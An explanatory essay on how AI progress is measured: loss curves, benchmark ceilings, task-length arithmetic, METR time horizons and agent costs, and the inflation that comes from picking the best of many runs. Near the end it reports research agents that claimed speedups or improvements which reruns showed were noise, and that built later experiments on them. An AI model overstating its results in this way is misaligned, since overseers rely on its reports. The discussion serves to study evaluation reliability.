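Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, so a model with a mediocre loss may be much more capable than its loss suggests. OpenAI's history from 2023 to 2025 is the best evidence for this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. A forecaster who saw only the loss figures would have reported almost no progress, even though the models were improving rapidly.

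### Why the fall since February is hard to interpret

The chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show whether returns are diminishing, even though a sevenfold acceleration looks like the opposite. Raschka wishes it showed training compute instead of dates, but OpenAI has not said how much compute each model used.

A rough calculation shows that the same points on the chart could reflect very different increases in compute. Suppose the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 applied to OpenAI's code, and the company moved from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 by adding compute alone. If the irreducible loss on this code were 0.4, the fall would have removed 29% of the reducible loss and taken about 9 times the compute. If the irreducible loss were 0.6, the fall would have removed 47% and taken about 65 times the compute. Better methods or data could also have produced much of the fall with no extra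 compute.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the timing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had two years of improvements to apply and unused compute for larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for this, since outsiders think the largest runs take three to four months. If gw is right, the line was unusually flat before February and unusually steep afterward, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The steep line covers only about nine months, so there has been little time to see whether the fall will slow.

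Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Every model was tested on the same sample, so its size matters more for how well it represents other text than for random error. The sample is one company's code, and a developer can get better at predicting code by training on more of it. Raschka thinks some future gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model improved in this way could have a much lower loss on OpenAI's sample without knowing any more chemistry or law.

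Changes in training data make loss on any fixed test harder to interpret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They judged that models trained on different text couldn't be compared fairly by their loss on a fixed dataset, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If data matters as much at OpenAI, part of any change in its loss may reflect how closely the training text resembles the test.

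The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may also distort the figures. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 900, but its average rises to 0.947. It would seem to have lost two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change would therefore hide real gains between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the slow period look slower than it was. It wouldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

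Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, though he accepts that it could be. Two facts are better answers to Ord than this doubt. OpenAI's models started solving open mathematical problems as their loss fell, which a fault in the test could not have caused. Anthropic's loss, measured on different code, has also fallen over time, although Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. These facts make it likely that pretraining really has improved, but they are weaker evidence that the improvement sped up sevenfold, because other measures of capability don't show a matching bend.

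In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model working on a benchmark problem can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Two models with the same loss may therefore benefit very differently from reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

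### From average loss to a particular skill

Even without reinforcement learning, it would be hard to tell from a model's loss whether it can find a security flaw or prove a theorem. Loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, most of which have little to do with any one skill. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test depend on understanding a subtle bug, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The average falls by 0.02. It would fall just as much if the model instead became very slightly better at predicting brackets, spaces and variable names throughout, without gaining any comparably valuable skill. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

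Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty of making these predictions to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. A model earns the mark if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones, so the result depends on the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers as well as that of the right one. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.10, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step from raw probability to accuracy weakened the relation with compute.

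It is less clear how often this spoils a forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. But Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy well on several popular benchmarks by fitting it directly to training compute, without using loss. They argue that predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss lets errors from both steps accumulate.

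The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues studied models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained with a consistent recipe and a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. A developer that keeps its recipe and has already seen a skill improve at small scale may be able to predict how much that skill will improve at larger scale. An outsider who knows only that a rival has increased its budget has neither advantage, and is usually asking about skills that no model has yet shown.

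### Tests with a ceiling

Benchmarks have a different problem, which can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that near 0% or 100%, models with widely different capabilities get nearly the same score.

The S-shaped formula behind the index shows how large the effect can be. Take a benchmark of difficulty 140 with a steepness of 0.1, and a series of models that each improve on the last by exactly 10 points of capability:

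| Capability | Expected score | Gain from the row above | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | | 0.4 |
| 140 | 50% | 23 points | 1.0 |
| 150 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| 160 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 |
| 170 | 95% | 7 points | 20 |
| 180 | 98% | 3 points | 55 |

In this example, capability rises by the same amount with each model, and the ratio of right answers to wrong ones multiplies by 2.7 each time. But someone who follows only the scores will see returns collapse after the third model. If each step also took ten times the compute, further spending would look nearly useless. The distortion is reversed when a benchmark is new. Scores rise slowly from zero and then climb quickly, so steady progress looks like a sudden acceleration.

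MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, was near this upper end in December 2025, when the best models scored around 90%. Further investment in AI could raise scores on it by at most another ten points, and probably less, since any question with a mistake in its answer key lowers the practical maximum. This limit on MMLU-Pro scores gave no reason to expect models to improve more slowly on harder tasks, and in the following year they began solving open problems in mathematics.

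Because scores can hit a ceiling, a flattening benchmark chart is poor evidence for the first premise unless scores on harder tests flatten too. But ceilings don't explain every case of diminishing returns. The scaling curves for loss flatten well before they reach their floor, and GPT-4.5's modest gain appeared on an index with no maximum score.

### Whether progress has sped up

A scale with no ceiling makes it possible to estimate how fast capability has grown. On Epoch AI's index, the yearly gain rose from 6 points to 14 once reasoning models arrived. The trend over several years is much more certain than the gap between any two neighbouring models. For example, the index puts o3 at 147.1 and the later o3-pro at 147.5, and each score lies within the other's error range.

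Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI capabilities had really begun to improve faster. Epoch AI used eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to model each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data.

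Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the capability index, the time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests). The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any exact growth rate. The analysis also can't isolate the cause, because developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the length of models' reasoning within the same few months.

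The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The test also had only about a year of earlier data, so it might have missed a real acceleration. Still, the result is consistent with progress speeding up mainly where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The three measures that did show acceleration draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. They overlap too much to count as three independent confirmations, and progress may have been slower in work whose quality is hard to check.

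The speed-up also came at different times for different companies. A recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), by the forum user nostalgebraist, breaks the index down by developer and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after its speed-up and Anthropic caught up after its later one, so a chart of the best score at each date can look as if the whole field accelerated twice. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may just have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Some observers instead attribute the later change to AI's growing help with research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a company can switch to a better kind of training only once, while help from AI could keep increasing as the models improve.

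## How small gains in accuracy can become large gains in task length

The best objection to the first premise is that returns can diminish on one scale while growing on another. Many jobs consist of a long series of steps that must all go right. A model that gets slightly better at every step can complete a much longer series, so a gain that barely shows on a test of short questions may greatly increase how much work people can give it.

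### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and any mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error fails the task, then it has a 50% chance of completing a task of some length n. When p is close to 1, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes n about ten times as large.

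| Accuracy per step | Gain from the row above | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 | 100 |

Each gain in accuracy is a tenth of the one before, but it still makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and also uses it to calculate the accuracy needed for a given task length. For the length to keep doubling, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92% and 96%. Someone who plots accuracy therefore sees progress slowing even though task length is growing exponentially at a steady rate.

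The formula has no term for compute, so it doesn't by itself imply that the returns on spending are better than the scaling laws suggest. Suppose errors fell at the same rate as the reducible loss does at the Chinchilla exponent, by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. A model that could complete 100 steps would complete 143, 203 and 290 after three such increases. Each increase adds more steps than the last, whereas the reductions in loss get smaller. But the third increase adds only twice as many steps as the first and takes a hundred times as much extra compute, so the number of steps gained per unit of compute still falls. Task length would grow in proportion to compute only if each tenfold increase removed 90% of the errors.

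The objection therefore shows that slow gains in accuracy need not mean slow gains in usefulness. Refuting the first premise as well would require evidence that errors fall much faster than loss does.

### A very long sum

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long chains of easy steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or its own plan, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

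The first experiment used open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first step right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best model had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first step. The benefits of size did not seem to diminish, but the researchers had at most four sizes from any one model family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

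Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse than at the start even with a flawless record, so the length of the record did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, probably because pretraining teaches models to continue a text in the most probable way, and another mistake is more probable after a series of mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long record well, but errors in it still affected them. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right.

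This effect breaks the assumption that steps are independent, but it can't cause the first error in a run because it starts only after an error. It therefore matters mainly on tasks where work continues after a mistake, and little on tasks that one mistake ruins.

Reasoning also lengthened the chains that models could complete in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100. The two models are the same size, so the difference came from R1's further training and greater inference compute. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their sum is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

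### Tasks that one error ruins

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) later measured how quickly the feasible length grows with model size. They tested five reasoning models from one family on problems such as adding up to 500 numbers, where one slip usually makes the answer wrong. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer, as the formula predicts. It fell by about two thirds over 26 numbers for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and over 364 numbers for the largest (70 billion).

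A model 47 times as large could thus handle sums about 14 times as long. According to the fitted curve, doubling the parameters made the feasible sum 1.6 times as long, and doubling the length took 2.7 times the parameters. By comparison, Liu and Gore derived an exponent of one third for model size, which means that halving the part of the loss due to size takes eight times the parameters. Length thus improved much faster with model size than loss did, but it still grew more slowly than model size itself. The larger models also used about as many tokens as the smaller ones to reach a correct answer. Since each token takes more computation in a larger model, each correct answer did too.

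For many tasks of this kind, a 50% success rate is far too low. A company that lets a model make irreversible payments may want it to succeed 99% of the time. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step completes 693-step tasks half the time, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of 10 steps or fewer. Further gains in accuracy multiply both lengths by the same factor, but the length at 99% starts much lower.

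### Tasks that allow repair

If a model can notice and fix its mistakes, it can complete longer tasks even with no gain in accuracy per step. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an unrepaired error, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, instead of 69. METR's original study of long tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found signs of such an improvement. Newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled on tasks without clear feedback, where errors are hard to notice.

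Repair takes extra compute, and its returns can diminish too. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 71 research and engineering tasks on which models revise a solution over many hours. Each run keeps its best verified score, so a later mistake wastes time but can't undo earlier progress. Average scores rose throughout, from 38.3 out of 100 at the end of the first measured interval to 44.9 at the end of the last. But the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%, and a few models produced most of the late gains.

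Early scores were a poor guide to which models would keep improving. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar scores in formal mathematics, but their scores then diverged. In systems and software engineering, models that did well on outside tests of scientific reasoning tended to keep improving, while tests of programming in large codebases better predicted the final score. With only five models in each category, these patterns are suggestive at best. Zheng and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping runs that seemed unlikely to gain enough to justify continuing. Applied to the recorded runs, it cut running time by about a third and the score by about 3%. The value of more inference compute therefore depends heavily on which model uses it and how far the work has progressed.

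### Time horizons

Nobody can count the steps in most real work, so time horizons use human working time instead. METR tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of success rate against the time skilled people take. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this time measures difficulty. An agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) usually takes much less time than a person on the tasks it completes.

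The horizon has grown exponentially. In METR's January 2026 revision, which used more tasks, the doubling time was about 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. The faster rate means growth of nearly sevenfold a year, which is in line with the figure implied by Epoch AI's index and faster than the growth in training compute.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are least certain for the best models, because METR had few tasks long enough for those models to fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon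 of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The same multiple of human time can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of fast doubling may be partly due to models passing through a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

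METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models lagged where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

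### Whether agents have a half-life

Toby Ord connected METR's measurements with the arithmetic of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If each minute of human work carries the same small risk of failure, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon.

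In METR's original data, however, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than a half-life implies. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Gus Hamilton persuaded him by fitting a curve that allows the rate to change during a task and finding that it fell for every model. As models improved, the rate dropped at every stage of the task, but the shape of its decline hardly changed. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but his gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with the reliability that much useful work requires.

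The failure rate may not fall during a task at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its average success rate drops from 100% to 58% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but only to 45% at two hours. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

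Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five leading models in METR's older release, two runs of the same task both succeeded more often than a constant rate predicts. This suggests that the rate rises during a task, or that human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for AI. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's conclusions also rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

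GPT-5's results show that real tasks can differ greatly from a series of equally risky steps. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that fails a task every time probably lacks something the task requires, so making fewer slips won't help it much. The formula's prediction of longer tasks therefore applies mainly to work the model can already do some of the time.

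### What longer tasks cost

METR tries to find the best performance each model can reach, so it uses compute freely. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks what that performance costs per hour of human work. If tasks get three times as long and cost three times as much, the hourly cost stays the same. If their cost rises faster than their length, AI becomes less competitive with human labour even as its time horizon grows.

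Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money spent on a task. People cost about $120 an hour however long the task, but models cost more per hour as they approach their limits. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its horizon levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The cost of OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 to $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord considers moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in inference compute. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models may be too high, because METR estimated them from the prices of the older o1.

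Ord's method probably overstates the costs, because the chart shows the horizon a model reaches when every task has the same spending limit. Suppose that raising the limit from $10 to $40 lets a model finish some eight-hour tasks, and that these successes raise its 50% horizon to two hours. The method divides $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour, even if the model usually completes a two-hour task for a dollar or two.

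The costs of individual runs in METR's public data are indeed much lower. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For successive leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and this share showed no upward trend. Horizons still doubled about every three months when only successes costing less than 1/32 of the human price were counted. These costs are estimated from token counts and list prices, and successful runs may be cheaper than typical ones. Still, the estimates are better evidence than the chart of what a completed task costs, and they give little support to the claim that rising hourly costs drove the trend.

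Longer tasks cost more in total. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts Ord's point that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by helping models use longer outputs. A developer pays for those outputs every time someone uses the model, but can spread the cost of training over all its users. However, the price of any given level of capability falls fast, so a task that is too expensive when a model first manages it may soon become affordable.

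## Why the best of many runs looks better than it is

Two training runs with the same recipe rarely get the same score, because each depends on a seed, a number that determines random choices such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Tests add more chance, because they contain a limited number of questions and a model may happen to do well on those particular ones. A developer that makes many runs and reports the best one will therefore tend to pick a lucky run.

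### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer trains identical models that all deserve a score of 70. Chance moves each measured score up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the developer trains two models and reports only the better score, that score is on average 0.56 points too high. The excess grows with the number of runs:

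| Identical runs | Average excess of the best score | Chance that some run scores 2 points too high | Average number of new records after the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 21% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 90% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | nearly 100% | 6.5 |

The line on a chart of the best score so far can never fall, because only a higher score replaces the old best. Run number k has a 1 in k chance of being the best yet, so records come quickly at first and then become rare. On a logarithmic axis for the number of runs, the line climbs by about a point with every tenfold increase, and a reader could easily mistake it for a scaling law.

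Comparisons over time are misleading when the number of runs changes. A developer that reports the best of 100 runs every year overstates each score by 2.5 points, so the difference between two years is about right. If it reports the best of 10 runs one year and the best of 1,000 the next, it seems to have improved by 1.7 points when nothing else has changed. A laboratory that starts running a hundred times as many experiments can therefore be expected to report a higher best score even if none of its ideas work.

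A hundredfold increase in runs added less than two standard deviations to the best score. Luck of that size can create a small lead or a new record, but not a gain as large as the 22 index points between GPT-4o and o3.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the best score usually reflects some merit as well as luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard statistical result to separate the two. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and independent measurement error has standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

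s² / (s² + e²)

If the true differences between candidates are as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead is real. If they are three times as large, 90% is real, and if they are half as large, only 20% is. Picking the best of many runs is most misleading when the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise, which is common once people have worked on a problem for years.

### Six expensive runs on NanoGPT

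METR ran into this problem in an experiment it published in July 2026. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR gave six AI models the code behind a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026 and let each work on it alone. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000. In most runs, 70–90% of the money was spent on experiments and the rest on the models. Experiments took such a large share because the agents had constant access to 32 chips.

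Training time and loss vary between runs of the same code, so a useless change can look like a speedup. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight. Averaging eight runs cuts the noise to about a third, but picking the best of many averages still favors lucky results. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants. If all of them were useless and each got an eight-run average, the best average would still look better than it should by slightly more than the standard deviation of a single run.

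METR therefore reran each solution that an agent had claimed as progress, along with the three best solutions for every $500 spent, at least 40 times. The original logs showed progress for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the reruns showed that their final code was no faster than the code they had started with. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips, a change the contest's maintainer called the "coolest one".

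Not every change that held up in the reruns was useful. The maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and about 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others depended too closely on the contest's exact target. One, for example, froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target.

### The expenditure horizon

METR estimated what people would have charged for gains of this size, to judge whether they were worth the money. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, and said most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind each contribution, and scaled its estimates up to match the contributors' figures. Both methods gave roughly 15 hours for each 1% improvement. METR used a rate of $150 an hour and rounded the cost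 to $2,500 per 1%, so $10,000 of human work should bring an improvement of about 4%.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two models whose apparent gains were only noise. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of how much people would need to spend. If people needed $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. Its measured speedup would be the same in both cases.

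A company cannot get twice the gain by running a cheap agent twice and keeping each run below the horizon. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples on the lower branches but can reach no higher, so a second agent of the same height finds nothing left to pick. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher. If the second agent instead starts on an untouched copy of the tree, it picks mostly the same apples, so the company can keep the better of two similar results but cannot add them together.

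The experiment probably understates what agents could do by late 2026. It left out Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the starting code already included some AI-made improvements, so some of the easier gains had already been made. METR also made only one long run per model. Its reruns established whether each piece of code was faster, but not how much another run by the same agent would have found.

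### Building on a lucky result

A lucky result does more damage when an agent uses it to choose its next experiment. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims about their experiments with the logged results. On the NanoGPT speedrun, only 16% of the results that agents called improvements had beaten the best result so far, and 60% of the follow-up experiments built on one of the false improvements. Rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most deliberate changes did.

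The agents' verdicts had some value there, since only 1% of the results they called failures were real improvements. On a set of chip-design tasks, however, 29% of the claimed improvements were real, compared with 31% of the experiments on which the agent gave no verdict.

*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating research agents, calls this problem "champion pollution". All the agents build on one shared best program, so a mistaken promotion distorts every later comparison. Suppose a change that does nothing is promoted because the program containing it scored 73 by luck, when its true score is 70. The useless change is now part of every agent's code, and a challenger with a true score of 72 will usually lose to the champion.

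Hu and Tang measured how much this effect can inflate the scores a program records for itself. They had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one test that started from an already good instruction, scores in the 16-question loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

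### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers can also pick lucky winners among finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased versions in private and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the version that became public took second place.

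To test how much scores vary by luck, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Both scores had margins of error of around 20 points, so the gap was unremarkable, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out. But ordinary variation is enough to inflate the highest of many scores. Margins of that size imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high until more votes arrived.

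The larger estimates in the paper are less reliable. According to a summary box, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the answer. In LMArena's own simulation, choosing the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes added about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance moves a rating by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high.

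*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, gives a formula in which the excess is proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of versions and n the number of votes. Going from 10 versions to 50 raises the excess by only about 30%, while collecting four times as many votes halves it. The note also argues that the simulation mixed up lucky scores with real differences between versions, and that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

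The version that scores best on a leaderboard may not be the best for other work. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 entry to appeal to human voters. More votes on the same entry would probably have confirmed its high rating, because voters liked its answers. Willison, a software developer, complained that the operators' first replies avoided the main issue, which was that developers could hide their failed versions. Outsiders could have used those versions to judge how well development was going.

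Neither side was neutral, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that every developer could test privately and that it had published this policy in March 2024, but it also promised changes. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test many versions, but a score from before release remains preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

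### Earlier lessons about seeds and tuning

Machine-learning researchers had found similar problems years before. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, from 2017, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. The same year, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom searched thoroughly for good settings for older LSTM language models, which then beat newer designs. Much of the apparent progress had come from tuning the new models more carefully than the old ones.

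Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about methods that teach computers to judge how alike two images are. They tested the methods under equal conditions and found that years of reported advances had produced only marginal gains.

Researchers still trust single runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) examined reinforcement learning for AI agents in a setting where success rates varied a lot between training runs. It used that variation to calculate how often a comparison of single runs would make the better method look worse. With a real gain of 7.7 percentage points, this would happen 33–44% of the time. Even with a gain of 20 points, it would happen in at least a quarter of comparisons.

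### Measuring the winner again

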